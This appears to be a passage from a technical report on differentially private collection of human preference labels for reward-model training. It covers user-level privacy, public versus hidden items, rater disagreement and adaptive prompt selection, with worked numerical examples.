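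Sometimes, however, many observations from one user are more useful than the same number from different users. Kent and colleagues show this for estimating d averages of which only k differ from zero. When each user has one observation, the search for the nonzero averages has to use everyone's reports. A device with on the order of k·log d observations can identify those averages on its own. If reward models behave similarly, a device with about 80 labels could find ten relevant features among 2,048, ignoring constants. This would avoid much of the penalty for hiding the features in the earlier sparse example.

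Protecting each label separately, instead of all of a rater's labels together, would allow less noise. Cai, Chakraborty and Vuursteen (2024), in *Optimal Federated Learning for Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Distributed Differential Privacy Constraints*, study servers that each hold many records and must protect each record individually. If each rater's phone is such a server, the privacy term for one-dimensional items depends on nm²ε² instead of nmε². But hiding individual labels doesn't hide a rater's general preference. With 100 labels and ε = 0.1, a phone's report could be about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely if its owner always preferred the cautious response as if they never did.

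### Many labels on public items

No published theorem appears to cover smooth preferences with public items and user-level local privacy. The closest result is by Zhang and colleagues, who treat the items as public but assume linear rewards and a trusted collector. At each training step, their method averages the gradients from each user's m labels, removes users whose average is far from the others', and adds noise proportional to the spread of the remaining averages, which is about 1/√m.

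They tested this on the TL;DR summarization data with 1,800 users and 50 labels per user. The trained Gemma-2-2B model won 39 percent of comparisons against its starting version at ε = 3, and 63 percent at ε = 8. Since every user had exactly 50 labels, the users were probably artificial groups of records. Real raters differ more from one another, so removing outliers could remove people with unusual tastes.

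Suppose each rater in the local model judges m public items spread over K cells, with m smaller than K. Most of the rater's items lie in different cells, so the device can't usefully average their labels. It can pick one label at random and use the whole privacy budget on it, which gives the same rate as one label per rater. Existing arguments suggest that no mechanism can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, because information about m different cells has to share one budget.

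Making the items public then has a smaller advantage. Each extra label improves the method for hidden items, but extra labels don't help when items are public until m reaches K. The ratio N_full/N_label therefore falls from about K to K/m, and the advantage disappears once m reaches K. In the worked example with 10,000 cells, collecting 126 labels from each rater, as in PRISM-X, would reduce the advantage from a factor of 10,000 to about 80.

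A developer that assigns the prompts can avoid this by giving each rater m similar items from a single cell. The rater's device can then combine all m labels before adding noise, and the error should fall as (nmε²)^(−2β/(2β+d)) if each cell has enough raters. The table gives orders of magnitude for an error of 0.01 with β = 1, d = 4 and a total budget of ε = 1 per rater, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

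| Items | Raters needed, one label each | Raters needed, ten labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Public, each rater's items in different cells | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Public, each rater's items in one cell | 10⁶ | 10⁵ |

### Raters who disagree

Disagreement among raters does no harm when each gives one label on an item assigned at random, because η is simply the average over raters. It matters when the developer relies on many labels from the same person. Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, let each user i have a personal probability pᵢ of answering 1. If these probabilities have mean p and variance σ², the average of k labels from one user has variance

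p(1 − p)/k + (1 − 1/k)·σ².

More labels from a user shrink the first term but don't change how much that user differs from everyone else. With p = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the variance is 0.25 for one label and 0.048 for 25, and it never falls below 0.04. Even if 20 raters each gave unlimited labels, their average would have a standard error of 0.045.

Their estimator, which needs a trusted collector, in effect uses at most about 1/σ² labels from each user, or 25 in this example. The two-stage local method should stop gaining much from extra labels at a similar number, because its interval has to be wide enough to include people with different tastes, which keeps the noise from shrinking much below σ/ε. In this example, it would be worth giving each rater ten similar items but not a thousand.

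Cummings and colleagues assume that the number of labels a person gives is unrelated to their tastes, but warn that this won't always hold. If chatbot users who give more labels also prefer longer answers, averaging over all labels will make longer answers look more popular than they are. Weighting each rater equally removes this bias among the people who take part, but not the bias from leaving out people who never take part.

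### Choosing the next prompt from earlier reports

A developer may want to choose prompts as the labels come in, for example by asking more about items where raters seem evenly split. This is safe for privacy if the choice depends only on randomized reports and public information. Suppose a rater sees item x₁ and sends report z₁, and the collector uses z₁ to choose item x₂. The probability of what the collector then sees is

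P(z₁ given x₁, y₁) · P(x₂ given z₁) · P(z₂ given x₂, y₂).

The middle factor doesn't depend on the rater's true answers, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio. Each of the other two can change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the total budget is 2ε, as it would be if the collector had fixed both items in advance. If x₂ depended on the true label y₁ instead, as in conversations that continue from the preferred response, the middle factor wouldn't cancel and could make the ratio infinite.

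The collector can also use one rater's report to choose another rater's prompt without further reducing the first rater's privacy. The two-stage method already does this, since the second half of the raters use an interval that the collector learned from the first half. The online method of Wu and colleagues likewise uses only randomized labels to choose which responses to compare next. But their guarantee covers each label separately, so a rater who returns for 100 rounds uses 100 privacy budgets.

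A choice that is safe for privacy can still bring back selection bias. Suppose the developer shows a second item to raters in groups A and B only if their first report was 1. If 80 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B truly prefer the second response on the first item, then at ε = 1 about 64 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B will see the second item. If each group's preferences split the same way on both items, the second item's labels will give an estimate of 0.57 instead of 0.45.

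The developer can avoid this by choosing each rater's prompts based on other people's reports. Alternatively, it can give every rater some chance of seeing the second item, say 0.9 after a report of 1 and 0.3 after a report of 0, and weight each label by one over that probability. Unlike the earlier correction for groups, this one doesn't require knowing the rater's traits, because the developer set the probabilities and has the reports that determine them.
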